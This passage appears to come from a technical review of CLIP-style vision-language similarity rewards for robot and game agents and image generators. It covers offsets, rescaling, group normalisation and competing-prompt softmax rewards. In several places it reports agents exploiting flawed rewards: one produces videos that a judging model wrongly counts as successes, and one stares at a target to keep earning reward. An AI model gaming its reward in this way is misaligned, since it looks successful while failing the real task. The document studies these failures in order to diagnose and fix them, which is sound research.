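| Close a drawer | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Open a drawer | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Insert a peg | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pick and place | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Push an object | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reach a position | 60 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
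| Close a window | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Open a window | 80 | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| Average | 37 | 0 | 28 | 38 |

Some of the zero success rates are weak evidence about the similarity reward. Every method failed at inserting a peg and at picking and placing, including the one Fu and colleagues propose, because the arm has to grasp an object first and rarely manages this by trial and error. Closing a drawer is a more informative test. An agent given only the similarity reward never learned it, while one given only a reward of 1 at the end learned it every time, so the arm must have succeeded by chance fairly often.

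When Fu and colleagues trained a policy to close a window using only the similarity as reward, the gripper moved close to the window and stayed there without touching the handle. In the door task, it moved to where it would have been after opening the door, also without touching the handle, and got stuck. If success ended the episode, the positive offset could explain the hovering by the window, but it doesn't explain why the gripper went to that particular spot beside the door. That looks more like an agent copying the most visible part of the final image. Fu and colleagues also computed the similarity along an expert's successful attempt at pressing a button, and it followed the expert's progress only loosely.

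The narrow band could explain the results in the last column of the table. Adding CLIP's similarity to the task reward made almost no overall difference (38% against 37%). At the weight used, 0.05, a similarity difference of 0.03 between two frames becomes a reward difference of 0.0015, which may have been too small to matter. With LIV the average fell to 28%, but this is weak evidence of harm because a single failed run out of five can lower a task's score by 20 points. When Fu and colleagues trained small extra networks on top of CLIP and also helped the agent to explore, the average rose to 70%.

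They blame the poor rewards mainly on domain shift, meaning that the encoder's training images differ from the pictures in the task. LIV, an encoder made for robots, should suffer less from this, yet it did no better than CLIP here. They expect larger models to reduce the problem, but not to remove it unless the encoder is trained on the task itself.

### Goals given as pictures

If the modality gap were the main problem, rewards should improve a lot when both the goal and the current state are images. In *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022) compared photographs from the same scene, photographs from the internet, drawings, and written instructions as goals in a simulated kitchen, where a robot arm turns burner knobs and opens a microwave and two cabinets. The main test was to pick out the frames that satisfied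 the goal from a collection of successful and failed attempts.

Across all their tests of this kind, the best versions of the method did about 14 times as well as random guessing. Images from the same scene worked better than internet photographs or drawings. None of these comparisons involves text, so the gap between images and text can't explain the differences. Rocamonde and colleagues describe the results for written goals as limited success.

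One of the two measures that Cui and colleagues used is very sensitive to an offset. It divides each frame's similarity by the sum over all frames, then adds up the differences from an ideal in which the goal frames have equal shares and the other frames have zero. Suppose the humanoid is kneeling in a tenth of the frames, with our similarities of 0.25 for those frames and 0.22 for the rest. The differences add up to 1.78, hardly better than the 1.80 for a reward that is the same in every frame. Subtracting 0.22 from every similarity first would bring the total to 0. Their other measure depends only on whether the highest-ranked frames satisfy the goal, so the offset doesn't affect it.

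This sensitivity matters because they used the measure to choose how to compare frames with goals. For written goals, the method that scored best compared changes. It subtracted the first frame's embedding from the current frame's, subtracted the embedding of a description of the start from that of the goal description, and compared the two differences. Each subtraction uses two embeddings from the same encoder, so it cancels what all images or all sentences have in common, which removes the gap. That may be why this method scored best, but the measure doesn't show how much of the improvement would carry over to an agent that learns from the reward.

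Kim, Seo and colleagues (2023), in *Guide Your Agent with Adaptive Multimodal Rewards*, came closer to isolating the effect of the gap. They used the similarity to label an expert's recorded demonstrations with rewards, rather than training agents to maximise it. They then trained a policy to predict the expert's action from the recent images and the sum of the rewards still to come. In use, the policy starts with a target for this sum and subtracts each reward it receives, so it can use the similarity to track its progress.

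One experiment used three simple video games designed to mislead an agent that learns by imitation. In one, the coin is always at the far right of the level during training, so an agent could learn to run right instead of learning to collect the coin. The test levels put the coin in random places. In all three games, a policy given rewards from frozen CLIP did better on the test levels than a similar policy that only received the instruction as text. When the coin was replaced by a blue gem, which the agents had never seen, and the instruction changed to match, the policy with rewards reached 77% of an expert's score, compared with 64% for the policy without them.

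Kim and colleagues then replaced the sentence with a photograph of the goal and used the distance between two CLIP image embeddings as the reward. This removed the modality gap, but the results were comparable to those with the sentence. That is good evidence that the gap was harmless in their setting. However, reward errors matter less there because the policy copies an expert's actions and never searches for high-scoring states, so training doesn't push it toward frames that CLIP scores wrongly.

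The method failed when a robot arm had to pick up a cup from a part of the table where no cup had been in training. Frozen CLIP did about as well as a policy without any text or similarity reward. Fine-tuning CLIP on the demonstrations raised the success rate from 20% to 51%. Kim and colleagues think the arm needs finer control than the games do.

### Unfamiliar pictures and inconsistent scores

Very abstract images are a harder test of domain shift. *ARM-FM* (2025) used CLIP rewards, including the correction with a second prompt, in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds where the agent is a red triangle and doors are coloured outlines. The agents made no progress on any task. The images look nothing like photographs, and a single image can't fully show the tasks' goals. A sentence can describe an agent that has picked up both keys, opened both doors and entered the goal room, but a frame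 shows where the agent is now and only hints at what it did before.

In *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest another cause, which is that CLIP often represents the task well enough but scores similar states inconsistently. For example, a pole leaning 15 degrees to the left is as far from upright as one leaning 15 degrees to the right, so both should get the same reward. The researchers fine-tuned a small part of the image encoder during learning, either to give such states equal scores or to make the reward change in proportion to the state. Neither method uses the true reward.

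The EPIC distance fell in all four environments. It fell most in CartPole, from 0.43 to 0.28, which corresponds to a rise in correlation with the true reward from 0.63 to 0.85. It fell least in a task where a robot arm reaches for a target, from 0.34 to 0.31, which corresponds to a rise in correlation from 0.76 to 0.80. Agents also learned faster.

Koussios and colleagues started with models they had already fitted to the true reward, rescaled to run from -1 to 1, rather than with raw CLIP. They stopped the fitting when the reward was good enough for an agent to solve part of the task. This should have removed much of the offset and widened the range, but the rewards were still noisy enough to slow learning. A text-goal reward can therefore have serious problems unrelated to its offset or range. It is less certain how often raw CLIP rewards fail because they are inconsistent rather than because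 CLIP doesn't recognise the goal. Their method didn't work when the starting model was too far from the true reward.

### Generative models as a source of rewards

A generative vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text, so a researcher can ask it whether a robot has completed its task and convert the answer into a reward of 0 or 1. This reward doesn't use cosine similarity, so it doesn't have the low values and narrow range of raw similarity rewards.

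In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) tested such rewards with Qwen3-VL, an openly available model. They trained an agent to put a nut on a peg, using only the model's judgements as the reward. The reward went up during training, but the robot never completed the task. It had learned to produce videos that the model wrongly classified as successes. In a second task, lifting a can into a bin with a robot arm, the model correctly classified every real success but also classified 26% of the clips of unfinished attempts as successes.

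The remedy was to rewrite the instruction, using a few demonstrations, until the false alarms stopped. For the can, this cut the false alarm rate to 0%, while the model still recognised 69% of the real successes. Agents then learned much better despite the missed successes. An agent can still learn when some successes go unrewarded, but it will seek out any state that is wrongly rewarded.

Gumbsch and colleagues also compared several reward sources on four Meta-World tasks, using policies that had started from demonstrations. The true reward led to peak success rates of around 60% to 80%. Without the rewritten instructions, only two of the reward models they tried solved any of the tasks, and both did far worse than the true reward. RoboCLIP, which solved none, compares a video of the agent with a video of a demonstration, so it has no modality gap. They didn't test CLIP with a text goal,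 so their results don't rank it against the generative models. But the results do show that rewards with no modality gap can fail in the same way as the one in the example of the gripper that waited by the window.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches more directly by checking whether each reward went up at 18 points where a task moves forward. The CLIP similarity, with their penalty for resembling the first frame, did better than having a larger model describe each frame in words. It was noisier in fine manipulation, where the important objects are small or partly hidden. The test measured ordering on a fixed set of frames, without an agent that searches for mistakes in the reward.

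CLIP is also much faster, which helps explain why researchers still use it. Gumbsch and colleagues queried their model only once per episode to save computation, while CLIP can score every frame. Recent work often adds the similarity to a task reward instead of using it as the only signal. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (September 2026) averages CLIP's similarity to several sentences about desirable states and adds the result to the task reward as a bonus. A second score, for undesirable states, goes into the part of the algorithm that enforces safety limits. Before using either score, the method adds 1 to the average similarity and divides by 2, so the possible values run from 0 to 1. This halves the differences between scores. With our illustrative numbers, the kneeling humanoid would score 0.625 and the others 0.61.

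## Rescaling the similarity score

The corrections that require the least work change only the similarity score and leave the encoders and the goal sentence alone. They subtract an offset from the score and divide by a scale, and they differ mainly in where they get these two values. Getting these values is awkward when nobody has yet produced the goal state, which is often why the goal is written as a sentence.

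### Fixed constants

The simplest correction subtracts a number $b$ from the similarity $R(s)$ and divides by a positive number $c$:

$$R'(s) = \frac{R(s) - b}{c}$$

For the humanoid, $b$ = 0.22 and $c$ = 0.03 give ordinary states a score of 0 and kneeling a score of 1. A designer can easily estimate $b$ without a successful example by letting the robot move at random and averaging the similarities. Estimating $c$ is harder because it requires at least one picture of the robot kneeling. Without one, the designer can divide by the standard deviation of the similarities from the random frames. If that is 0.01, kneeling frames will average 3, but the designer won't know this until the robot kneels.

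Published constants usually come from other kinds of images. *Optimizing Stochastic Policy Geometry for Few-Step Flow Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains image and video generators, divides CLIP's temperature-scaled similarity by 30. CLIP multiplies cosines by 100, so the result is 3.3 times the cosine, and 0.30, about the average for matching COCO pairs, becomes 1. The humanoid would score 0.83 when kneeling and 0.73 otherwise, because this rescaling does not remove the offset.

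*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* multiplies the CLIP bonus by a confidence gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the difference between two similarities, and sets the gate's constants from unlabelled data. One variant collects 500 of these differences from a random policy. The gate is 0 at their median and 0.5 at a distance of one interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the sample). This requires no successful examples, but the gate also rises for frames whose difference is far below the median, so it measures how unusual a frame is rather than how good.

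The only test of this variant, on a simulated race track, is uninformative. Collision costs exceeded four times the limit in 8.0% of the variant's episodes, compared with 2.5% for agents without CLIP. But no policy in either group completed even one stage of the route, and the comparison used five training runs for one group and two for the other.

### Signal and nuisance variation grow together

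Suppose similarities have a standard deviation of 0.03 within each group of frames, equal to the difference between the groups' averages. Subtracting 0.22 and dividing by 0.03 gives kneeling frames an average of 1 and ordinary frames an average of 0, but it also raises the standard deviation within each group to 1. If the similarities are normally distributed, 16% of ordinary frames score higher than the average kneeling frame, both before and after the correction. Dividing by $c$ magnifies the difference between the groups and the spread within them equally, so their ratio, which determines the quality of the reward, stays at 1.

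A pose that scores 0.28 without kneeling gets a rescaled reward of 2, which is still higher than the reward for kneeling. Rescaling can help with training problems, such as a large constant in the value function or an entropy bonus that outweighs the reward. But no function of the similarity alone can give different rewards to two frames with the same similarity.

### Running mean and variance

A running normaliser estimates the constants from the rewards the agent is currently getting, so it needs no examples at all. After each reward $r$, it moves its mean $m$ and variance $v$ a small step $\beta$ towards the new value:

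$$m \leftarrow m + \beta(r - m), \qquad v \leftarrow v + \beta\big((r-m)^2 - v\big), \qquad r' = \frac{r - m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. As the policy improves, the mix of frames changes, which changes the reward for any particular frame. The table shows this for the humanoid, assuming a spread of 0.01 within each group and statistics that reflect the current policy.

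| Share of frames kneeling | Running mean | Running standard deviation | Reward for kneeling | Reward for other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.220 | 0.010 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| 10% | 0.223 | 0.013 | 2.0 | -0.2 |
| 50% | 0.235 | 0.018 | 0.8 | -0.8 |
| 90% | 0.247 | 0.013 | 0.2 | -2.0 |
| 100% | 0.250 | 0.010 | 0.0 | -3.0 |

Kneeling always gets the higher reward, so the best policy stays the same in episodes of fixed length. The value function's target, however, changes with the statistics. At $\gamma$ = 0.99, the return from kneeling forever is about 200 with the second row's statistics and 22 with the fourth's. Soft Actor-Critic also learns from old experience, so if its buffer stores normalised rewards, identical frames stored at different times will have different rewards. Storing the raw similarity and normalising it when drawing a batch removes this inconsistency, but the target still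 changes. Freezing the statistics after an initial random phase stops the drift, but the scale then depends on random frames.

If a fall ends the episode, the drift also creates a growing incentive to fall, because the reward for an ordinary state drops from 0 per step at first to −2 per step later. The average normalised reward is near 0 however well the robot performs, so it is useless for tracking progress.

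Subtracting a running mean is safer inside a policy-gradient update than inside the reward, because no value function has to track the changing mean. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the classical algorithm REINFORCE uses such a baseline to make its gradient estimates less noisy without changing their average.

### Percentiles and the recalibration of RoboCLIP

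Percentile rescaling stretches the middle of a sample of scores to the interval from 0 to 1 and clips everything outside it:

$$R'(s) = \min\left(1, \max\left(0, \frac{R(s) - q_5}{q_{95} - q_5}\right)\right)$$

Here $q_5$ and $q_{95}$ are the scores below which 5% and 95% of the sample fall. A few extreme scores hardly affect these percentiles but would affect the minimum and maximum.

Gumbsch and colleagues used this formula on RoboCLIP, one of the baselines in their comparison of reward models. The version they tested uses S3D, a video encoder trained on narrated instructional videos, instead of CLIP. It takes the dot product of two video embeddings without scaling them to length one, so the score depends on the lengths of the vectors as well as how closely they align. Scores for successful demonstrations of the same task differed by up to three orders of magnitude. RoboCLIP's problem was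 therefore widely varying scores, rather than the narrow range seen with CLIP.

The learning algorithm needed rewards between 0 and 1 because it started from a policy and values trained on binary rewards. For each task, Gumbsch and colleagues took every possible 32-frame clip from three demonstrations and computed its dot product with the target demonstration. The 5th and 95th percentiles of these scores set the scale for the whole training run. This rescaling put the rewards in the right range, but RoboCLIP still solved none of the four tasks.

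This recipe depends on demonstrations, which a text goal is supposed to make unnecessary. Random frames could replace them, but clipping can then give ordinary poses the same reward as the goal pose. Suppose the humanoid's random frames never show it kneeling, and their similarities average 0.22 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The 95th percentile is about 0.236, so most kneeling frames get a reward of 1, and so do 5% of the ordinary ones. An agent that finds one of those ordinary poses has no reason to leave it. Without the upper clip, the average kneeling frame would score 1.4, so kneeling would still be the better choice.

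If half of the sample showed kneeling, the percentiles would be about 0.207 and 0.263. Ordinary frames would then average about 0.23 and kneeling frames 0.77, and clipping would lose little. Clipping can even help if some wrong pose scores far above kneeling, because it reduces that pose's advantage, though at best to a tie.

### Normalising within a group

Researchers who train image generators often compare samples with one another instead of estimating constants in advance. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model produces a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt, and each output's advantage, the number that decides how strongly training reinforces it, is

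$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The method computes the offset and scale from the group itself, so it needs no successful example. For a text-goal reward, a group could be several attempts from the same starting position, scored against the same sentence. The method then removes any offset specific to that sentence.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the advantages independent of how much the outputs differ. Sun and colleagues illustrate this for text-to-image training with two groups of CLIPScores, one containing 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390 and the other 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369. Both groups get advantages of -1.342, -0.447, 0.447 and 1.342, although the differences in the second are ten times smaller and may be noise. Adding the usual stabiliser of 0.0001 to the denominator would reduce the second group's advantages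 by only about 8%.

*Pref-GRPO* (2025) had already called this problem "illusory advantage" and showed that the size of the update is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards. According to *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026), normalising the rewards of only two samples keeps only the sign of their difference. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error in a prompt's normalised gradient estimate that grows as one over the variance of the rewards. If the standard deviation of the rewards fell from 0.03 to 0.01 while the noise stayed the same, this bound would be nine times as large.

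Sun and colleagues argue that the magnified differences lead the generator to chase every small gain in the score, so that the score keeps rising while the images get worse. Their alternative, Super-Linear Advantage Shaping (SLAS), makes two changes. It raises each output's difference from the group mean, $\Delta r_i$, to a power greater than one while keeping its sign:

$$\tilde{A}_i = \text{sign}(\Delta r_i)\,|\Delta r_i|^{1+\gamma}$$

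In this formula, $\gamma$ is a positive hyperparameter, not the discount factor. With $\gamma = 1$, a difference ten times as large produces an advantage a hundred times as large, so small differences hardly affect training. SLAS also replaces the group's standard deviation with that of the whole batch, which preserves the relative sizes of differences between groups.

The comparison used DanceGRPO, which adapts GRPO to image generators and normalises within groups, with the same mix of CLIP and the preference scorer HPS-v2.1 as its reward. GenEval checks whether an image has the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. UniGenBench++ uses a large model to grade images on ten qualities, and was applied here only to the larger generator, FLUX.1 Dev.

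| Test | Untuned model | DanceGRPO | SLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| GenEval, FLUX.1 Dev | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| UniGenBench++, short prompts | 61.08 | 60.64 | 62.60 |
| UniGenBench++, long prompts | 69.22 | 65.72 | 68.32 |

SLAS beat DanceGRPO on every row, but its improvement over untuned FLUX was small, and the untuned model was better on long prompts. Sun and colleagues attribute the long-prompt result to the short prompts in the training data. On GenEval's counting questions, FLUX's score fell from 0.74 to 0.64 after tuning with SLAS and to 0.52 with DanceGRPO.

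The evidence for the mechanism is less direct. DanceGRPO's fall from 0.66 to 0.54 shows that these rewards did damage, but its CLIPScore barely rose during training. HPS-v2.1 did rise towards the end, so if a rising score hid worsening images, it was this preference score. The comparison with DanceGRPO also tests both changes at once, so it can't separate the effect of the power from that of the new denominator.

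### Does dividing by the group's spread do any good?

Ge and colleagues defend dividing by the standard deviation. In their analysis, a prompt's reward variance bounds the curvature of its training objective, so the division makes training take larger steps where the objective is smooth and smaller ones where it curves sharply. They tested this on language models learning mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, normalising per prompt did better than no normalisation or one scale for all prompts. With 7 billion parameters, they couldn't distinguish the three statistically.

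Their theory assumes an exact gradient and a reward that is always correct, so there is no noise to magnify. A reward of 0 or 1 also limits how much the scale can vary. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), on training language models to make recommendations, calculates this limit for groups of eight. If a group has at least one success and one failure, its standard deviation lies between 0.354 and 0.535, so normalisation can magnify one group at most 1.51 times as much as another. With a graded score, the standard deviation has no such minimum. If seven outputs tie and the eighth is better by the smallest possible step, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.47, the same as a single success among seven failures.

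Experiments with language models fit this distinction. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved the quality and variety of answers when the reward was graded and noisy, but had little effect when it was sparse and noise-free. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* found mostly small effects and dropped the division. CLIP similarity is a graded, noisy reward, so these results support calculating the scale from more than one small group.

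Some image-generation methods already divide the scores in every group by a single value for the whole batch. According to *CANDOR* (2026), the implementation of Flow-GRPO, another adaptation of GRPO to image generators, subtracts each group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. *Optimizing Stochastic Policy Geometry* divides by the largest group standard deviation in the batch, so small differences within a group of similar scores stay small.

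A shared scale can unbalance training when one agent trains on several goals. With a batch-wide denominator, a goal whose similarities spread three times as widely as another's, perhaps only because of its wording, gets nine times the total squared advantage. Training then concentrates on that goal whether or not its signal is better. Dividing within each goal's group removes this imbalance but also magnifies the noise of goals that CLIP can barely detect.

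Mixing several rewards creates a similar problem. A CLIP difference of 0.03 has little effect when added to a reward that jumps from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues describe GDPO, which normalises each reward separately before adding them. This gives the CLIP score a meaningful effect on the total, but it also amplifies the score's nuisance variation by the same factor.

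## Scoring the goal against competing prompts

Rescaling can't separate two frames that have the same similarity to the goal sentence, because that similarity is its only input. Comparing each frame with competing prompts, which are sentences that describe something other than the goal, adds information. If the goal is "a humanoid robot kneeling" but a frame matches "a humanoid robot standing" better, the robot is probably not kneeling, even if the frame's similarity to the goal sentence is unusually high. This comparison is also closer to what CLIP learned in training, since half of its loss measures how well it picks the right text for an image out of many texts.

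### From similarities to a probability

The usual way to combine the scores is the softmax, the function inside CLIP's loss. Let $g$ be the embedding of the goal sentence, $n_1, \dots, n_K$ those of the competing prompts, and $x$ that of the current frame. The reward is the goal's share of the total:

$$p(s) = \frac{\exp(x \cdot g/\tau)}{\exp(x \cdot g/\tau) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(x \cdot n_k/\tau)}$$

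As with the raw reward, the sentences need encoding only once. Each new frame then takes three steps:

1. Take the dot product of the frame's embedding with that of each sentence.
2. Divide each similarity by the temperature $\tau$ and exponentiate it.
3. Divide the goal's number by the sum of all of them.

With one competing prompt, the score depends only on the frame's similarity to the goal minus its similarity to the competitor.

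| Goal's lead | Reward at temperature 1/100 | Reward at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| -0.03 | 0.05 | 0.493 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 0.005 | 0.62 | 0.501 |
| 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.507 |
| 0.10 | 0.99995 | 0.525 |

Suppose kneeling frames have a similarity of 0.25 with the kneeling sentence and 0.22 with the standing one, and standing frames have the reverse. A softmax over the two sentences at CLIP's own temperature gives a reward of 0.95 per step for kneeling and 0.05 for standing. A robot that stands for a whole episode then gets 5% of the return of one that kneels, compared with 88% when the reward is the raw similarity.

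Adding competitors lowers the reward. If 31 competitors all trail the goal by 0.03, the goal's probability is 0.39, although it still has the highest score. A competitor that trails by 0.10 has almost no effect, because its exponentiated score is about 22,000 times smaller than the goal's. The reward therefore depends mostly on the strongest few competitors.

### What cancels and what doesn't

If something about a frame, such as its lighting, raises its similarity to every sentence by the same amount, the increase cancels in the softmax, as it does in CLIP's loss, and the reward stays the same. The amount can differ from frame to frame, so the softmax removes more than subtracting a fixed offset would. In particular, it removes the frame's average similarity to all texts, which is the part of the raw reward that is the same for every goal.

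The gap direction still matters if the prompts lie at different positions along it. In the notation used earlier for that direction, with $r_n$ for the competitor's deviation from the text average, the lead is

$$x \cdot g - x \cdot n = (b_x + r_x)(r_g - r_n) + x_\perp \cdot (g_\perp - n_\perp)$$

Suppose the goal sentence lies 0.02 further towards the images along the gap direction than its competitor. Images average 0.39 along this direction, so the goal's lead in similarity rises by about 0.008 in every frame. At a temperature of 1/100, this multiplies the goal's odds by 2.2 and raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.69 in a frame that should be a tie. The frame's own position matters much less, since moving a frame 0.02 towards the texts changed the raw reward by about 0.009 but changes the lead by only 0.0004. Competing prompts thus turn most of the nuisance variation along the gap direction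 into a constant bias for or against the goal.

Biases of this kind, whatever their cause, can be large. In *VLM-RL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024) rewarded a simulated car for half its similarity to "the road is clear with no car accidents" minus half its similarity to "two cars have collided with each other on the road". They clipped this difference to an empirically chosen range of -0.03 to 0, then rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. The range suggests that the collision sentence usually scored higher, by up to 0.06, even though the car can't have been in a collision most of the time. A softmax at temperature 1/100 would have given a reward of 0.002 at the bottom of that range and 0.5 at the top. Rescaling the difference avoids this problem and keeps the order of the frames, but someone has to find the right range.

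### Subtracting the chance level

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *MineDojo*, used the softmax to train agents in the video game Minecraft. Their reward model, MineCLIP, is a version of CLIP that they fine-tuned on 640,000 pairs of clips and transcripts from narrated YouTube videos. It embeds the agent's last 16 frames together. For the goal "shear a sheep", the competing prompts include "milk a cow" and "hunt a sheep". With $N$ prompts in total, including the goal, the reward is

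$$r = \max\left(p - \frac{1}{N},\ 0\right)$$

The fraction $1/N$ is the probability of picking the goal by random guessing, so a frame gets no reward unless the model assigns the goal a higher probability than that. *RL-GPT* (2024) uses MineCLIP with the same formula and 31 other Minecraft tasks as competing prompts, so $1/N$ is 1/32, or about 0.03.

Fan and colleagues compared this formula with the plain probability and with the change in probability from one step to the next. In all three cases the agent also received a reward for completing the task. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs.

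| Task | Probability above chance | Plain probability | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 | 8.6 | 7.6 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

This small correction has a surprisingly large effect. The subtraction should help if success ends the episode, because the plain probability gives the agent a small reward for every step it doesn't finish. The cut-off at zero also removes reward differences between frames in which the model doesn't detect the goal. The experiment doesn't separate these effects, and the results varied widely between runs (the standard deviation for milking a cow was 37 percentage points).

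When the reward is the probability itself, an agent can earn it repeatedly by looking at a target that doesn't move. Fan and colleagues found that an agent looking for a portal could learn to stare at it from a distance, because each step with the portal in view earned the same reward. Rewarding the change in probability removes this incentive. Those rewards add up to the final probability minus the initial one, so staring earns nothing after the first look. This version worked better for static objects but failed with the farm animals. Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2023), in *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep*, avoided rewarding staring in a different way. They dropped the competing prompts, subtracted 21 from MineCLIP's raw score, and rewarded the agent only when the score reached a new high for the episode.

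Competing prompts can't compensate for an encoder that embeds the images poorly. With OpenAI's original CLIP in place of MineCLIP, the agents never succeeded at any of the eight tasks that involved animals or monsters. An agent rewarded only for success won 48% of the time on one of these tasks, fighting a spider. Fan and colleagues suspect that the game's creatures look so unlike real ones that CLIP's signal was worse than none.

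### Rewards of 0 or 1

A reward of 0 or 1 has no offset, so an agent gets no reward for stalling. Mahmoudieh and colleagues found that such a reward worked better than the similarity itself on their robot-arm tasks. To avoid tuning a threshold, they computed the dot products of the image with the goal text and with several negative texts, and gave a reward of 1 if the goal text scored highest and 0 otherwise. This argmax rule needs no temperature because only the order of the scores matters.

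They applied the rule to the model they had trained on spatial captions. To write the captions, they used CLIP to locate each named object in images from random robot movements, then applied simple geometric rules. For example, if the first object's horizontal coordinate was larger than the second's, they captioned the first as being to the right of the second. Agents trained on the argmax reward did as well as agents trained on the objects' true positions or with a method that learns its reward from photographs of the goal. The competing prompts suited this model well because it had learned in training to distinguish captions such as "left of" and "right of" for the same pair of objects.

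*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023) gives a reward of 1 if the goal's softmax probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$, and 0 otherwise. The episode ends as soon as the agent receives a 1. The competitors are other goals that an agent can achieve in the same environment. They are drawn at random and then kept fixed, because redrawing them would change the reward for the same frame. The table gives the lead the goal needs over its competitors, calculated from the softmax formula with a temperature of 1/100 and assuming that all competitors score equally.

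| Threshold $\beta$ | Lead needed over 1 competitor | Lead needed over 31 competitors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.034 |
| 0.9 | 0.022 | 0.056 |
| 0.99 | 0.046 | 0.080 |

In the kneeling example, where the lead is 0.03, a threshold of 0.9 would accept the average kneeling frame with one competing prompt and reject it with 31. A threshold chosen for one set of prompts therefore doesn't carry over to a larger set.

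Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real successes. Baumli and colleagues measured this trade-off on recorded attempts in Playhouse, a simulated home where an agent finds, lifts and moves objects. The trade-off improved as the models grew from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Agents trained on the larger models' rewards also did better on goals they had not trained on, as measured by the true reward. In a second environment, an emulated Android phone, the goal was to open a particular app. Descriptions of the final state, such as "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android", worked better than commands such as "Open [TASK]", probably because CLIP learned from captions, which describe pictures.

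In both environments, the agents' true reward rose along with the model's reward, but it stayed lower because the model sometimes rewarded failures. Within their training budget, Baumli and colleagues didn't see the true reward fall while the model's reward kept rising. But the first reward ends the episode, so a false positive earns the agent the same reward as a real success, and the agent has no reason to continue to the real goal.

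A thresholded reward, like any sparse reward, gives the agent no guidance until the agent first earns it, and raising $\beta$ to prevent false alarms makes this worse.

### Rewarding the change in the loss

Another way to reward progress is to pay for each step's improvement in the softmax loss, which is $-\log p$. Ogino, Toizumi and Ito (2025), in *CURVE*, used this to train an agent that corrects the brightness of photographs in a few steps. At each step the agent picks four numbers that define a tone curve, which maps old brightness levels to new ones. The goal sentence is "a good photo of" followed by the name of an object in the picture, and the one competitor is "a bad, saturated, blacked out photo of nothing". If the picture contains several kinds of object, they average the losses. With $L_t$ for the loss before step $t$, the reward is

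$$r_t = 200\,(L_t - L_{t+1})$$

Ogino and colleagues omit the temperature from the softmax, which is equivalent to setting it to 1, so the probability barely moves from 0.5 and the loss falls by about half of any increase in the lead. Multiplying by 200 makes the reward about 100 times the change in the lead, so raising the lead from 0 to 0.03 gives a total reward of about 3. The softmax is nearly linear over this range. Any constant bias between the two prompts almost cancels out because it is present before and after the step.

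The comparison method trained the same network to lower the loss directly, without reinforcement learning. Both results are peak signal-to-noise ratios in decibels, where a higher value means the image is closer to a well-lit reference photograph.

| Test photographs | Trained directly on the loss | Reward for the change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| LOLv1 (dark) | 12.56 | 17.35 |
| LOLv2, real (dark) | 15.84 | 18.83 |
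| LOLv2, synthetic (dark) | 16.99 | 17.92 |
| SICE (too dark or too bright) | 12.46 | 15.81 |

When the researchers ran both versions for 20 steps, the directly trained one improved and then got worse, while the other settled at a good result. Both used the same CLIP scores, so the experiment shows that the training method helped, but it doesn't compare the softmax with raw similarity. The direct version also trained for only 15,000 iterations, compared with 750,000 for the other. The agent has little room to exploit errors in the reward because it can only adjust a tone curve, so it can't produce a strange picture of something else.

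### Choosing the competitors

The softmax reward measures whatever distinguishes the goal sentence from the competing prompts. The table shows how much this can matter for the humanoid if all three frames have a similarity of 0.15 with "a bowl of soup". The frame of the robot lying on the floor has similarities of 0.22 with the kneeling sentence, 0.20 with the standing sentence and 0.25 with "a humanoid robot lying on the floor". The kneeling and standing frames have similarities of 0.21 and 0.20 with the lying sentence.

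| Competing prompts | Kneeling | Standing | Lying on the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Standing | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| Standing, lying on the floor | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The reward is useless when the competing prompt is the soup sentence, because any picture of the robot matches the kneeling sentence better. When the competing prompt is the standing sentence, a robot that lies down gets nearly the full reward. It resembles the kneeling sentence no more than a standing robot does, but it resembles the standing sentence less. A frame with a similarity of 0.20 to the kneeling sentence and 0.15 to the standing sentence would even get a higher reward than a frame of a kneeling robot. An agent that maximises this reward will look for such states.

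The softmax probabilities add up to 1 even when a frame fits none of the prompts, and in that case small differences or a constant bias determine which prompt scores highest. A neutral competitor such as "a humanoid robot" can help, since it fits all the robot's poses about equally well. The other competitors should share as much wording as possible with the goal sentence, so that the shared part cancels, and together they should cover the states the agent is likely to reach. A paraphrase of the goal is a bad competitor because it scores as high as the goal itself and holds the goal's probability at or below about 0.5.

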